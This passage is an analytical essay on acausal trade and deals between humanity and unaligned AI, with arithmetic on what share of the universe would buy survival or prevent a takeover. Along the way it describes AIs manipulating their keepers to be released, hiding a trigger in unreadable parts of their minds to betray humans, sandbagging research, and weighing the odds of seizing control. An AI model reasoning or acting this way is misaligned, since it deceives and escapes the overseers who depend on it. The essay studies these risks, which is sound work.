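| A thousandth of the universe | 0.1% | 8 million | 72 million |
| A hundredth of the universe | 1% | 80 million | 720 million |
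| Half the universe | 50% | 4 billion | 36 billion |
| Everything | 100% | 8 billion | 72 billion |

(Own arithmetic, with Matolcsi's ceiling for the delay, certain payment and no margin.)

Since only 8 billion shares exist, winners with a 10% chance of success could buy at most a ninth of each losing world, even if they gave away everything they had. At even odds they could trade half of their own universe for half of a losing one, but Soares didn't see why they would want to. They would be filling half a universe with paperclips to get half a universe of fun elsewhere, when they could have used that half for fun at home. He also argued that it takes the fewest resources to make paperclips in a universe that a paperclip maximiser already runs, and to build good societies in one with a friendly AI.

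Matolcsi concedes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that winners can't get half a universe by giving up less than half of one. He also agrees with Soares about a worse version, in which people ask a real AI for half the universe and use that half to run simulations that reward its copies. If they gave 1% of the universe back as a reward, the AI would end up with 51% instead of 100%.

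Some people would have little reason to ask for so much. One commenter on Soares's post would take a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, including the commenter's loved ones, over a 99% chance of extinction, whatever the other 1% held. Another objected that this confuses enjoying other people's company with thinking it good that they exist. Someone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible would value a larger share, but would also lose the most by paying for it.

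Matolcsi does suggest one larger request that isn't for territory. If an AI wants to fill the universe with something horrible, the winners could offer it a lot to give up the worst parts of its plan. If giving those up made the universe worth 1% less to the AI, it would need 80 million whole shares in return to break even at even odds (own arithmetic).

### Releasing an AI for half the universe

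Most of *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* is about a bargain people would have to make before any AI had taken over. They have a paperclip maximiser locked in a computer and offer to release it if it agrees to spend half the universe on what they want. Both sides seem to gain, since the AI gets nothing while it is locked up.

Soares expects that the AI will get out by manipulating its keepers, or that some bureaucracy will release it because a competitor is close behind. He sets these problems aside and imagines that a single person, whom the AI can't manipulate, decides whether to release it, but the bargain still fails. Once free, the AI can take everything, so it has a reason to keep its word only if that person's decision depended on whether it would keep it.

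Suppose the keeper doesn't fully understand the AI's code but thinks it looks like the kind of AI that honours bargains. The keeper guesses there is a 50% chance of getting half the universe, an expected share of a quarter, and releases the AI because this seems better than waiting for the next one. The keeper would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same. The AI will eventually see that its choice about handing over half the universe made no difference to its release, and that refusing gets it twice as many paperclips.

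How much people could ask for depends on how well they can tell the two kinds of AI apart. If they release an AI that would keep the bargain with probability *a*, and one that would break it with probability *b*, an AI with linear values should hand over a fraction *r* only if

a × (1 − r) ≥ b

To get half the universe, people must therefore be at least twice as likely to release an AI that would pay as one that wouldn't. If they have a 90% chance of releasing an AI that would pay and a 60% chance of releasing one that wouldn't, they can get at most a third. If the two probabilities are equal, they get nothing (my arithmetic).

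An AI that would keep its side of a deal has a reason to make its mind easy to read. But it has an even stronger reason to look trustworthy while planning to cheat, and a cheating AI could offer people any argument that an honest one could. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its mind that people don't understand. Alien superintelligences can read the password, so the AI cooperates with them and betrays humans, who can't.

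He doubts that anyone who could rule out such tricks would need the bargain, since they would probably understand minds well enough to build an aligned AI. They could also drive a much harder bargain by keeping the AI in storage unless it wrote a new AI that would verifiably spend 99.9% of the universe on human values and 0.1% on paperclips. If it refused, they could try another AI.

Asking for less doesn't help much. When an imaginary opponent asks for only one star system, Soares answers that a superintelligence could become confident enough to refuse even that. It would need about 75 bits of evidence that its keeper's decision didn't depend on its own, which it might get by scanning the keeper's brain or noticing that the keeper never looked in the right place. He says the AI will consider whether the keeper's decision about it in particular depended on what it would do, even though people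 may well be more likely in general to release aligned AIs than unaligned ones.

A large request is also harder to specify. People who want half the universe spent well have to tell the AI what that means in terms it can't misread, which Soares considers as hard as a central part of alignment. If they taught it with examples labelled good and bad, they would mislabel some bad things that looked good, and it might learn to produce whatever they would label good. Matolcsi's request to leave people alone on Earth largely avoids this problem because it doesn't require the AI to create an ideal future.

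His trade also avoids the main problem, as long as the winners can see or predict what the AI does before they reward it. The winners would have aligned superintelligences to help them, whereas the keeper has to decide alone and before the AI acts. One commenter accepted Soares's argument against large fractions but thought he had not ruled out small ones, between a millionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources.

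Wei Dai thought Yudkowsky had encouraged the hope Soares was attacking. About 15 years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued that smart players should cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even in private, because less capable players would otherwise predict that they would defect. Wei Dai said that, for AI, this argument seems to imply that if alignment is impossible, people should cooperate by building an unaligned superintelligence, and it should cooperate by treating them well.

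Yudkowsky replied that the less capable players he had in mind could still simulate the others accurately, and that he hadn't realised the discussion was about humans. He doubted he had ever called such agents friendly, but he thought they would coordinate well with each other, "and not so with us". People who would build the AI regardless of what it would do are much more like Soares's rock with "cooperate" written on it.

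Another commenter still hoped that a complete updateless theory would tell an agent to choose as if it didn't yet know which agent it was. An AI that reasoned this way might treat people well even without payment, although the commenter admitted the idea could be crazy. Someone who shared the intuition replied that an AI wouldn't need to reason this way to take over the world.

### AIs that want only to survive

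An AI that wants only to survive, protect its reward signal or finish a huge but limited task has much less use for a whole universe. Matolcsi would ask such an AI to build a successor aligned with humanity and hand over power. The successor could contain a rule protecting the old AI and leaving it enough room to finish its task. He would reward simulated AIs with a chance to survive or achieve their goal:

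| What the AI does | Chance the winners give it |
|---|---|
| Hands power to an aligned successor | 100% |
| Keeps power but leaves people safe and free on Earth | 50% |
| Harms people unnecessarily | At most 25% |

He leaves the last group some chance partly for moral reasons and partly so that the offer doesn't count as a threat.

Suppose handing over power would lower an AI's chance of survival by one percentage point if it is in the real world, but raise it from 50% to 100% if it is in a simulation. The AI should hand over power if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is more than about 2% (own arithmetic). People would then get nearly the whole reachable universe in return for keeping some simulated AIs running.

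He adds a rule so that the scheme doesn't encourage takeovers. If a simulated AI is capable of scheming but lets people train it to be aligned, the winners will save a copy from before its values changed. They will later revive that copy and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then gave up power.

The scheme's weakness is that other civilisations could make the same offer. Greenblatt argued that this competition would leave humans without an especially good deal, though they could still trade with whichever civilisations ended up with those resources. Matolcsi agreed that this part of his plan probably wouldn't work, and that the AI would probably be unwise to give everything to humans. He also accepted that the scheme depends on the AI not being updateless.

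Competition is a much bigger problem for this request than for the request to spare Earth, because an AI can give the whole universe to only one bidder.

Soares also doubts that an AI with a limited goal would leave much for people. He expects an AI that cares only about its own reward to use the entire universe to keep that reward at its maximum for as long as possible. He admits that the last star system might add very little security, so people would have a better chance of getting a star than a galaxy, and a better chance still of getting an asteroid.

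### The price of preventing a takeover

Before any AI takes over, people could also promise one a share of the future if it doesn't try to seize control. Matolcsi already believes that if things go well, people should pay the AIs that work for them in planets or even percentages of the universe.

Suppose the AI has linear values, a probability *t* of taking over if it tries, and nothing to gain from a failed attempt. An attempt is then worth a fraction *t* of the universe on average, while holding back is worth *q* × *x*. It should hold back only if

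x ≥ t ÷ q

If *t* is 10% and the AI is certain of being paid, people have to offer it a tenth of the universe, or 800 million whole shares. Buying survival after a takeover takes only 80 shares at even odds. The price is 10 million times higher because people are asking the AI to give up a one-in-ten chance at everything, rather than a hundred-millionth of what it already has. A small group of enthusiasts couldn't raise that much. Everyone would have to give a tenth of their share, or a government would have to pay on their behalf.

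People with linear values wouldn't gain from the deal either. They would be trading a 90% chance of keeping the universe for the certainty of keeping 90% of it. If the AI thought they were only 50% likely to pay, and they did pay, they would keep only 80%. The deal makes sense for people who care more about staying alive than about the last tenth of their resources.

The AI also has to consider whether people will still be in control when the payment is due. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they would keep their word and a 20% chance that another AI will have taken over by then, the share people must offer it rises to a quarter of the universe. People might also have to pay several AIs. Ten AIs, each with a 10% chance of taking over, would together want the whole universe.

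An AI with diminishing returns would accept much less. If its utility is the square root of what it has, the least it would accept is (*t* ÷ *q*)².

| The AI's chance of taking over | Whole shares, linear values | Whole shares, square-root values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 8,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 800,000 |
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million |
| 50% | 4 billion | 2 billion |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | 6.5 billion |

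(Own arithmetic, with certain payment and no margin.)

An AI with a limited task could want even less. If it needs one galaxy to finish the task and has no use for more, people can offer it that galaxy, which is 0.4 of a share. It should accept if it thinks they are more likely to keep their promise than it is to take over. If it doesn't think so, offering a second galaxy won't help, so the main difficulty with this kind of AI is making the promise believable.

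### Deals with early AIs

Several recent proposals concern AIs that would accept a low payment. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes compensating misaligned AIs for helping to make later, more dangerous AIs safe. These early AIs would appear too soon to have a good chance of taking over themselves. *Making deals with AIs* argues that an AI with a low chance of escaping might accept a fairly small reward for admitting that it is misaligned. It could also tell people about its goals and stop deliberately underperforming on research.

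Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends trying to make AIs risk-averse, so that small payments are enough if the AIs turn out to be misaligned. Small payments wouldn't make an AI much more able to take over. They are also easier to promise credibly, because they take little from people and people can build up a long record of making them. A payment of a tenth of the universe would have neither advantage. Forethought would combine risk aversion with other safeguards.

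Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* goes further and proposes giving AIs some of the things they want when this takes few resources. It compares this to satisfying hunger, and suggests that satisfying the AIs might have prevented the takeover in a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. This could work for an AI that wants a high reward now, but Soares's AI, which wants to protect its reward for as long as possible, would be much harder to satisfy.

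The AI also has to believe the offer. Lukas Finnveden argues in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* that people should explain the situation to increasingly capable AIs, offer them alternatives to working for humans and compensate those with different goals for their help. But he says in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* that AIs are in a poor position to judge whether people are telling the truth.

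Finnveden therefore proposes that AI companies adopt a policy on when they intend to be honest with AIs. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops the idea and notes that people routinely lie to AIs to test them and that developers control much of what AIs see and believe. An AI might suspect that an offer is fake, or that someone has tampered with its judgement of it. A policy helps only if the AI believes that the company has adopted it.

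Suspecting a test could also make an AI less willing to attempt a takeover. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that its apparent opportunity is a test, its chance of success halves. If it doubts the promised payment equally, *q* also halves and the price stays the same (own arithmetic). An honesty policy would lower the price most if it convinced the AI that the payment was real but left it unsure whether the opportunity was.

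An AI doesn't have to be conscious to make such a deal. Alexa Pan, who studies these deals at Redwood, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs only need to act as though they can make deals. Giving AIs the legal right to own property and enforce contracts might make payment more certain and allow many small trades instead of a single huge one. But those rights would restrain an AI only while someone else was strong enough to enforce the law against it.

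### Whether the AI would keep its side

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects deals in which people let an AI become superintelligent in return for a large share of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans evolved a sense of honour because a good reputation is useful among people who deal with each other repeatedly, and that training is unlikely to give an AI anything like it. Even humans often abandon their promises once they become much more powerful, as European colonists did when they broke treaties with Native Americans.

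The AI would have no practical reason to keep its word either, since nobody could punish a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a case where both sides badly want a deal because a reckless company is two months away from building a rival AI that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. Even if the first AI could bind itself to a deal, people couldn't tell whether it had done so or was lying or mistaken. It could give them tools for checking its mind, but they couldn't be sure the tools worked.

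They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working one is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing. If you can't tell them apart, you might buy whenever you think the car has more than an 80% chance of working (own arithmetic). But a salesman who knows you can't tell will offer you the broken cars.

Their argument doesn't rule out deals between agents that can read each other. In 2014, researchers at MIRI described FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences could cooperate in a similar way, but that humans couldn't do so with a superintelligence.

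The deals that Redwood and Forethought discuss reverse the order. The AI cooperates first, while people are still in control, and people pay it afterwards. *Making deals with AIs* suggests that people could even delay payment until they have advanced AI to check whether the first AI cooperated. They would need to stay in control until then, but they wouldn't need to know today what the AI was thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs might keep deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable humans.

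They doubt that a weaker AI can bind the more capable one it becomes, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. The AI's demands would grow too. An AI with linear values might accept 1% of the universe while it had a 1% chance of taking over, but if that chance grew to 10%, it would want 10% (own arithmetic). People would have to use the time the deal gave them to keep the AI's chance from growing, or renegotiate while they still had enough to offer.

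## Whether people who won would pay

The payment comes due when the people who owe it are already safe. In a world where humanity won, nobody threatens Earth, and people could keep the galaxies set aside for the AI and use them for something they would enjoy. They would see no effect from handing the galaxies over.

Suppose a woman values saving the people in a world where alignment failed at 10% of her own share of the universe, and the coalition asks her to give up 1% of her share. If alignment is equally likely to succeed or fail, a policy of paying is worth 4.5% of her share before she knows the outcome, because she has an even chance of gaining the equivalent of 10% or losing 1%. Once she knows that alignment succeeded, she would only lose 1% by paying (own arithmetic).

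A similar case is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him from a cash machine when you get there. Anthony DiGiovanni, in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, points out that once you reach the machine, you are better off keeping the money. Soares says he would pay because when he imagines refusing at the machine, he imagines dying in the desert. He says this reasoning doesn't involve a promise.

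Paying is harder to justify for the winners than for the hitchhiker, who received a ride. The winners' own success at alignment saved them, so they would be paying for a rescue in a possible world where alignment failed. That takes the same updateless reasoning they hope the AI will use. If they won't reason that way, an AI that can predict them has no reason to spare anyone.

Some concern for other branches could be enough to make a winner pay, if history really does split into branches and some of them fail. Winners don't know what the AIs in the failed branches did, so a winner might treat her own choice as evidence about what people like her choose. If she pays, other winners probably pay too, so AIs in losing branches probably expected payment and left people alive. This reasoning fails if every branch succeeded, because then there are no losing branches where people could have been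 spared.

Soares expects competent civilisations to look for the points where their own history could have gone wrong, and to pay whoever could save the branches where it did. His doubts are mostly about whether humanity's survivors could afford it.

### Leaving it to others

Even if many winners want the payment made, each would rather someone else made it. If an AI spares people, everyone who hoped for that benefits, including those who gave nothing. Economists call something like this a public good, and they call leaving others to pay for it free riding.

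Paul Christiano's essay *Moral public goods* applies the idea to things people want for moral reasons. He imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, each of whom earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together, so he cares a millionth as much about any one peasant. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, so a noble gets only a hundredth as much satisfaction from giving a coin away as from keeping it. But if a tax takes one coin from every noble, the peasants gain a thousand coins, which is worth ten times as much to each noble as the coin he lost (own arithmetic for the two ratios). Every noble would therefore vote for the tax, even though none would give voluntarily.

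The payment to the AI works similarly. The next table assumes even odds and Matolcsi's ceiling, so the payment is 80 whole shares. The third column shows the minimum value each person must place on the rescue for the deal to be worthwhile, if the deal would fail without them.

| Who pays | What each gives | Least value of the rescue to each | Loss to the total if one drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
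| 80 people | Everything, or 250 billion stars | One whole share | 1.25% |
| 8,000 people | 1%, or 2.5 billion stars | 1% of a share | 0.0125% |
| 8 billion people | 2,500 stars | 1 part in 100 million of a share | 1 part in 8 billion |

(Own arithmetic.)

Spreading the payment over more people makes cheating easier but less worthwhile. If only 80 people are willing to pay, there is very little free riding, because the price isn't met if even one of them backs out, but each makes an enormous sacrifice. With 8 billion payers, nobody would notice a missing contribution, but a person who cheats saves only 2,500 stars out of 250 billion.

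Christiano's example depends on everyone being about equally generous. A commenter on the essay objected that generosity varies, so whenever a typical person supports redistribution, the quarter of the population most in favor could probably fund it alone. The objection is stronger for paying an AI than for Christiano's kingdom, because the price is so small compared with what people own. Another commenter suspected that people give to the poor largely to be seen as good, even if only by themselves. Someone with that motive would pay the AI without waiting for others.

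### Pledges that depend on other people

The usual remedy for free riding is an assurance contract, a pledge that binds you only if enough other people sign. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that these contracts probably would not work on a large scale. If everyone has to sign, a single refusal cancels the deal. If 90% is enough, each person gains by signing only if the deal would otherwise fall just short, which is unlikely in a large group.

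People have less reason to join the deal the more confident they are that it will succeed. Suppose the coalition asks 1,000 people for 10% of their share each, and the contract takes effect if 800 sign. If one of them thinks that each of the others has an independent 80% chance of signing, there is about a 3% chance that her signature decides whether the contract takes effect. At even odds of alignment, she should sign if she values the rescue at more than about 17 times her contribution. If she thinks the others are each 85% likely to sign, her chance of being decisive falls to about four in a million, and she would have to value the rescue at nearly 300,000 times her contribution (own arithmetic).

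Forethought considers several improvements. Dominant assurance contracts pay the signers a little if the deal fails, but this doesn't stop people from free riding in the hope that it succeeds. Quadratic funding matches people's donations, but somebody has to supply the matching money. Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that no voluntary scheme can guarantee that everyone contributes to a public good of this kind, though the proof covers only some single-round schemes.

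The payment to the AI already includes a kind of assurance contract, because the winners owe nothing to an AI that would have killed everyone. If the predicted total is too small, the AI refuses, and everybody keeps their galaxies. Nobody therefore has to worry about giving to a collection that falls short, and the only temptation left is to free ride on one that would have succeeded anyway.

An extra refund clause would do harm, because an AI with linear values responds to the average payment across all winning worlds, and no single world has to reach the full price. If the price is 80 shares, and half the worlds raise 60 while the other half raise 100, the average is 80 and the AI can accept. If each world's pledges were void when they totaled less than 80 shares, the first half would pay nothing, the average would fall to 50, and the AI would refuse (own arithmetic). The winners should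 therefore hand over whatever they raise, even if it is less than the full price.

People also can't know the exact price, since it depends on what the AI believes. That reduces free riding, because any extra contribution might make a difference. *Distributed public goods provision* (Christiano, 2020) proposes a norm that suits this situation, which is to give 100 times what you would personally gain if the good received 1% more funding. Suppose a 1% larger payment would make the AI a tenth of a percentage point more likely to accept, and you value the rescue at 10% of your share. At even odds, you would give 1% of your share under this norm, and 8,000 people like you would cover the price (own arithmetic). If everyone knew the exact price, the norm would give strange answers, because an extra 1% would usually change nothing.

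People whose choices are correlated with other people's have a further reason to contribute. Forethought discusses evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose elsewhere. Someone who reasons this way can't expect to free ride, because if she keeps her galaxies, she should expect people like her to keep theirs. Forethought thinks even a 1% correlation could matter a lot if there are enough such agents.

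If voluntary methods fail, people could be taxed, which Forethought currently thinks is the best approach. But a tax just large enough to cover the price at even odds would still take 2,500 stars from every person who thinks the payment is wrong. Forethought is pessimistic about social pressure because communities that can apply it may contain only hundreds or thousands of people. That is a serious limit for most public goods, but a community of 8,000 people giving 1% each could fund this one.

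Forethought also describes a stranger way to free ride. People who expect someone to propose a deal could alter their own minds to stop caring about the good. The organiser, knowing they would refuse, would leave them out, and they would get what they used to want for free. If everybody did this, there would be no deal. An organiser could respond by promising to include everyone who ever cared, but Forethought worries that this would lead to a race to commit first.

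### Promises to a later self

Matolcsi fears that his own values will change after a success, even without such scheming. He is afraid now that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a small part of the universe to prevent it seems obviously right to him. A million years after everything turned out well, he expects that feeling to be much weaker. He may have become a total utilitarian by then, and giving up ten good planets may seem like a waste. He wanted to make a commitment now that would urge his future self to pay anyway.

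Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, advised him to promise only that he would think carefully about the argument after a success, and pay if it still seemed good. Shlegeris thought acausal trade could be very dangerous and saw no need to make strong commitments before anyone understood it.

If someone is known to pay for good treatment of people in distant worlds, AIs might blackmail them by threatening to treat those people worse. Forethought raises a similar concern about moral public goods in general, that a group able to pool its resources for something all its members value is also easier to threaten with something they all hate.

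Matolcsi agreed about blackmail, but worried that "thinking carefully" would be too easy a way out for a future self who was no longer in danger. He suggested promising to go ahead if there turned out to be no serious further drawbacks and the costs and benefits were still roughly what they had seemed in 2024.

Wei Dai thought neither version was a commitment, because nothing anyone does today can bind the people who will exist after a success. He compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever becomes rich, and whose vow the adult would ignore. Since nobody knows whether the winners will pay, Wei Dai concluded that Matolcsi's argument is much weaker. Ben Pace, another participant in the thread, had known a few adults who made such vows to themselves, but he wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through.

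Matolcsi accepted that he couldn't bind himself, but he liked the comparison. He thought that a child who solemnly promised to spend one hundred-millionth of his future fortune on action figures would usually keep the promise as an adult. For a billionaire, that would be $10 (own arithmetic). Wei Dai asked why the adult would bother. He thought people today might keep such a promise because they are morally uncertain and think they may owe something to their former selves, but he doubted that people in the far future would think so.

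Whether people who won would pay depends a lot on how many of them contribute. With a 10% chance of alignment success, a tenfold margin and a 50% chance of payment, the price is 14,400 whole shares. If everyone contributed, the billionaire would pay $1,800. If only one person in a thousand did, the billionaire would pay $1.8 million (own arithmetic), much more than most people would spend to satisfy a wish they had as children.

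Greenblatt thinks a commitment is needed only under fairly narrow assumptions. That seems right when the AI can predict the winners well, because it will respond to what they will actually decide, and a promise matters only if it changes that decision. A promise could matter more to a young AI that can't predict them, but an AI clever enough to take over the world would presumably realize, as Wei Dai points out, that the promise doesn't bind anyone.

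People could make a binding promise by building it into the AIs that will act for them. Someone might build updateless decision theory into AIs, which might then keep using it forever. Wei Dai likes that even less than relying on a promise. He invented the theory but no longer fully endorses it, because too many problems with it remain open. If his future self follows something like it, he wants that to be because it seems right to him then. Another commenter connects the dispute to value lock-in, the worry that people alive now will fix the values of everyone who comes later. A promise strong enough to reassure an AI would have some of that effect, although only on a very small part of the universe.

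In the end, Matolcsi sided with Shlegeris against making any very direct commitment. He expects people to work out how to deal with blackmail, but thinks nobody should promise specific actions until then. He still meant to keep a promise that begins with remembering the fear, if humanity wins and he is alive to see it.

### Whether paying would be a mistake

A total utilitarian has good reason to break the promise to pay. At even odds of alignment, Matolcsi's maximum price for one Earth is 200 galaxies, or about 20 trillion stars. Even if the winners could settle an Earth-sized population around only one star in a million, they would give up room for 20 million such populations to save one (own arithmetic).

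Soares thinks the exchange is even worse than that, because he guesses that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, just as two people can have a better time in the same room than in separate rooms. This barely changes how much value the winners would lose by giving up a small share. If the value of a universe grew with the square of its size, giving up one part in 100 million would lose two parts in 100 million of the value (own arithmetic). The same assumption makes a lone surviving Earth seem worth very little, but only to someone who judges a world by its size.

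Matolcsi doesn't judge it that way, because he cares about the particular people on it. When a commenter questioned whether this was coherent, he replied that the commenter was probably right, and that such arguments had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism over the past year. But he thinks of his moral views as a parliament of different theories, in which common-sense concern for living people still holds far more than one seat in 100 million. He also suspects that every moral theory is somewhat incoherent in the end. If everyone let each theory spend resources in proportion to its seats, one seat in 100 million would just cover the price at even odds (own arithmetic).

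Matolcsi was angrier about how opponents of the payment talk. Soares and Yudkowsky tell people that AI will very probably kill their children. If Soares's real objection is that the survivors would prefer to spend their galaxies on something else, Matolcsi thinks Soares should tell people that too. He told Habryka that anyone who would refuse to spend a hundred-millionth of their resources on saving the children had lost the right to appeal to people's feelings about them. He didn't object to utilitarians who never made that appeal. His complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't answer the utilitarian's objection, since someone could stop mentioning children and still refuse to pay.

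Habryka says losing humanity's future is vastly worse than the deaths of a few billion people, which he compares to a few decades of population growth. He thinks this is true under nearly all common-sense ethics, and that ordinary people want to be good stewards of the future. On this view, a payment that saves only Earth saves the less important part. Greenblatt also cares mostly about the long-term future, but he isn't sure that most people would find it extremely bad if an AI took the rest of the universe and eventually left humans in control of the solar system.

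### A multiplier on success

Habryka calls the trade a multiplier on humanity's success, meaning that it needs some success to multiply. If people never align an AI anywhere, they have nothing to trade with, and no argument from game theory will make an AI care about them. Hearing about the trade therefore shouldn't make anyone less pessimistic about alignment. Habryka adds that the trade leaves humans with fewer planets overall, but spread across more worlds.

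His description is accurate for planets, but it understates how much the trade improves the odds of survival. Suppose alignment has a 10% chance of success, and every AI that takes over accepts the break-even price. Without the trade, humans would control an average of 800 million shares' worth of resources across all worlds. The trade reduces that by only 72 shares and raises the chance that people on Earth survive from 10% to 100% (own arithmetic, leaving out people who die in the takeover).

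Habryka also doubts that the trade should change what anyone does today. He argues that the trade doesn't change which worlds are better than others, so people should still try to control as much of the future as possible, if only to have more to bargain with. That follows for someone who cares about the whole universe. For someone who cares only whether people survive, raising the chance of alignment from 10% to 20% would matter enormously without the trade, but hardly at all if the trade were certain to work. Since the trade is far from certain to work, even that person has good reason to want alignment to succeed.

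Greenblatt objected to how Soares had presented the matter in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He thought its good arguments were only against humanity getting a large fraction of the universe, but that most readers would conclude that an AI will kill everyone whatever decision theory implies. Matolcsi predicted that a poll would show most readers had drawn that conclusion. Habryka read the post as making a narrower claim, that decision theory gives pessimists about alignment no new hope, but he agreed that a section on this trade would have improved it.

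### Recreating Earth instead

Habryka isn't sure that winners who want more people to survive should trade at all. They could recreate Earth in their own universe, as a reserve or a simulation, and he expects that to be a lot easier than paying an AI elsewhere. If a recreated Earth took up one star system, the resources needed for one rescue at even odds would be enough to build about 20 trillion of them (own arithmetic).

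Another commenter similarly suggested that friendly AIs could simulate many possible histories, find people who were about to die, and take them out of the simulation to live in the real world. The commenter thought the winners might then need to ask only that an unaligned AI kill people instantly and painlessly.

Whether this counts as a rescue depends on what the winners want. Copies can provide many experiences of living on an Earth that survives, using very few resources, which is enough if the winners want as many of those experiences as possible. But if they want an AI to spare the actual people it could kill, copies elsewhere don't help, because those people still die. Greenblatt thinks common-sense morality favors the second aim. By its standards, he says, there is little good in running simulations for this purpose, but it is quite normal to rescue aliens who would have rescued us.

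Habryka meant the proposal partly as a reductio. He said that anyone could win an argument this way. If you wanted to claim that AI progress will be slow, you could promise to spend your part of the universe simulating Earths where it is slow, and then tell people that they will almost certainly experience slow progress. He thought Matolcsi was making a similar move in objecting to the statement that AI will kill everyone.

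The comparison works against a scheme that only adds simulated survivors, but Matolcsi's trade is supposed to change what the AI does in the real losing world. Greenblatt makes this point when he says the trade could save lives even in the view of someone who believes in a single universe and cares about nothing outside it.

### The people inside the simulations

Matolcsi's version with simulations has a moral problem, because each simulation contains a population facing an AI takeover. If the simulated humans are conscious, and the winners run enough simulations to make an AI think it is probably in one, the scheme puts more people through a takeover than it could save. With a 10% chance of success and ten simulations in each winning world, there would be 100 simulated takeovers for every 90 real ones, with 8 billion people in each (own arithmetic). The winners would stop an AI that began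 killing people needlessly, but Matolcsi's rules still allow some killing while it takes power.

Matolcsi hopes to keep the simulated humans unconscious, but that requires philosophical zombies to be possible. These would behave exactly like people but have no experiences. One commenter thought they were impossible. If so, any simulated human who behaved exactly like a real one would be conscious.

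Matolcsi had also treated his own consciousness as some evidence that he wasn't in one of these simulations, since he probably wouldn't put conscious humans in them. Stephen Fowler, another commenter, replied that a zombie version of Matolcsi would have the same brain and reach the same conclusion. Someone else answered that a zombie has no beliefs in the sense that matters, so a conscious person knows something a zombie doesn't.

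The afterlife that Matolcsi would offer to conscious simulated people would take few resources compared with the payment. But he acknowledges that some people don't believe every harm can be compensated, and that it may be hard to guarantee that everyone ends up grateful to have lived while respecting their free will. Greenblatt's alternative of predicting the AI without running it would avoid these problems, provided that is possible. If it isn't, someone who supports the trade because they don't want an AI to kill their friends would have to accept an AI killing strangers in the simulations.
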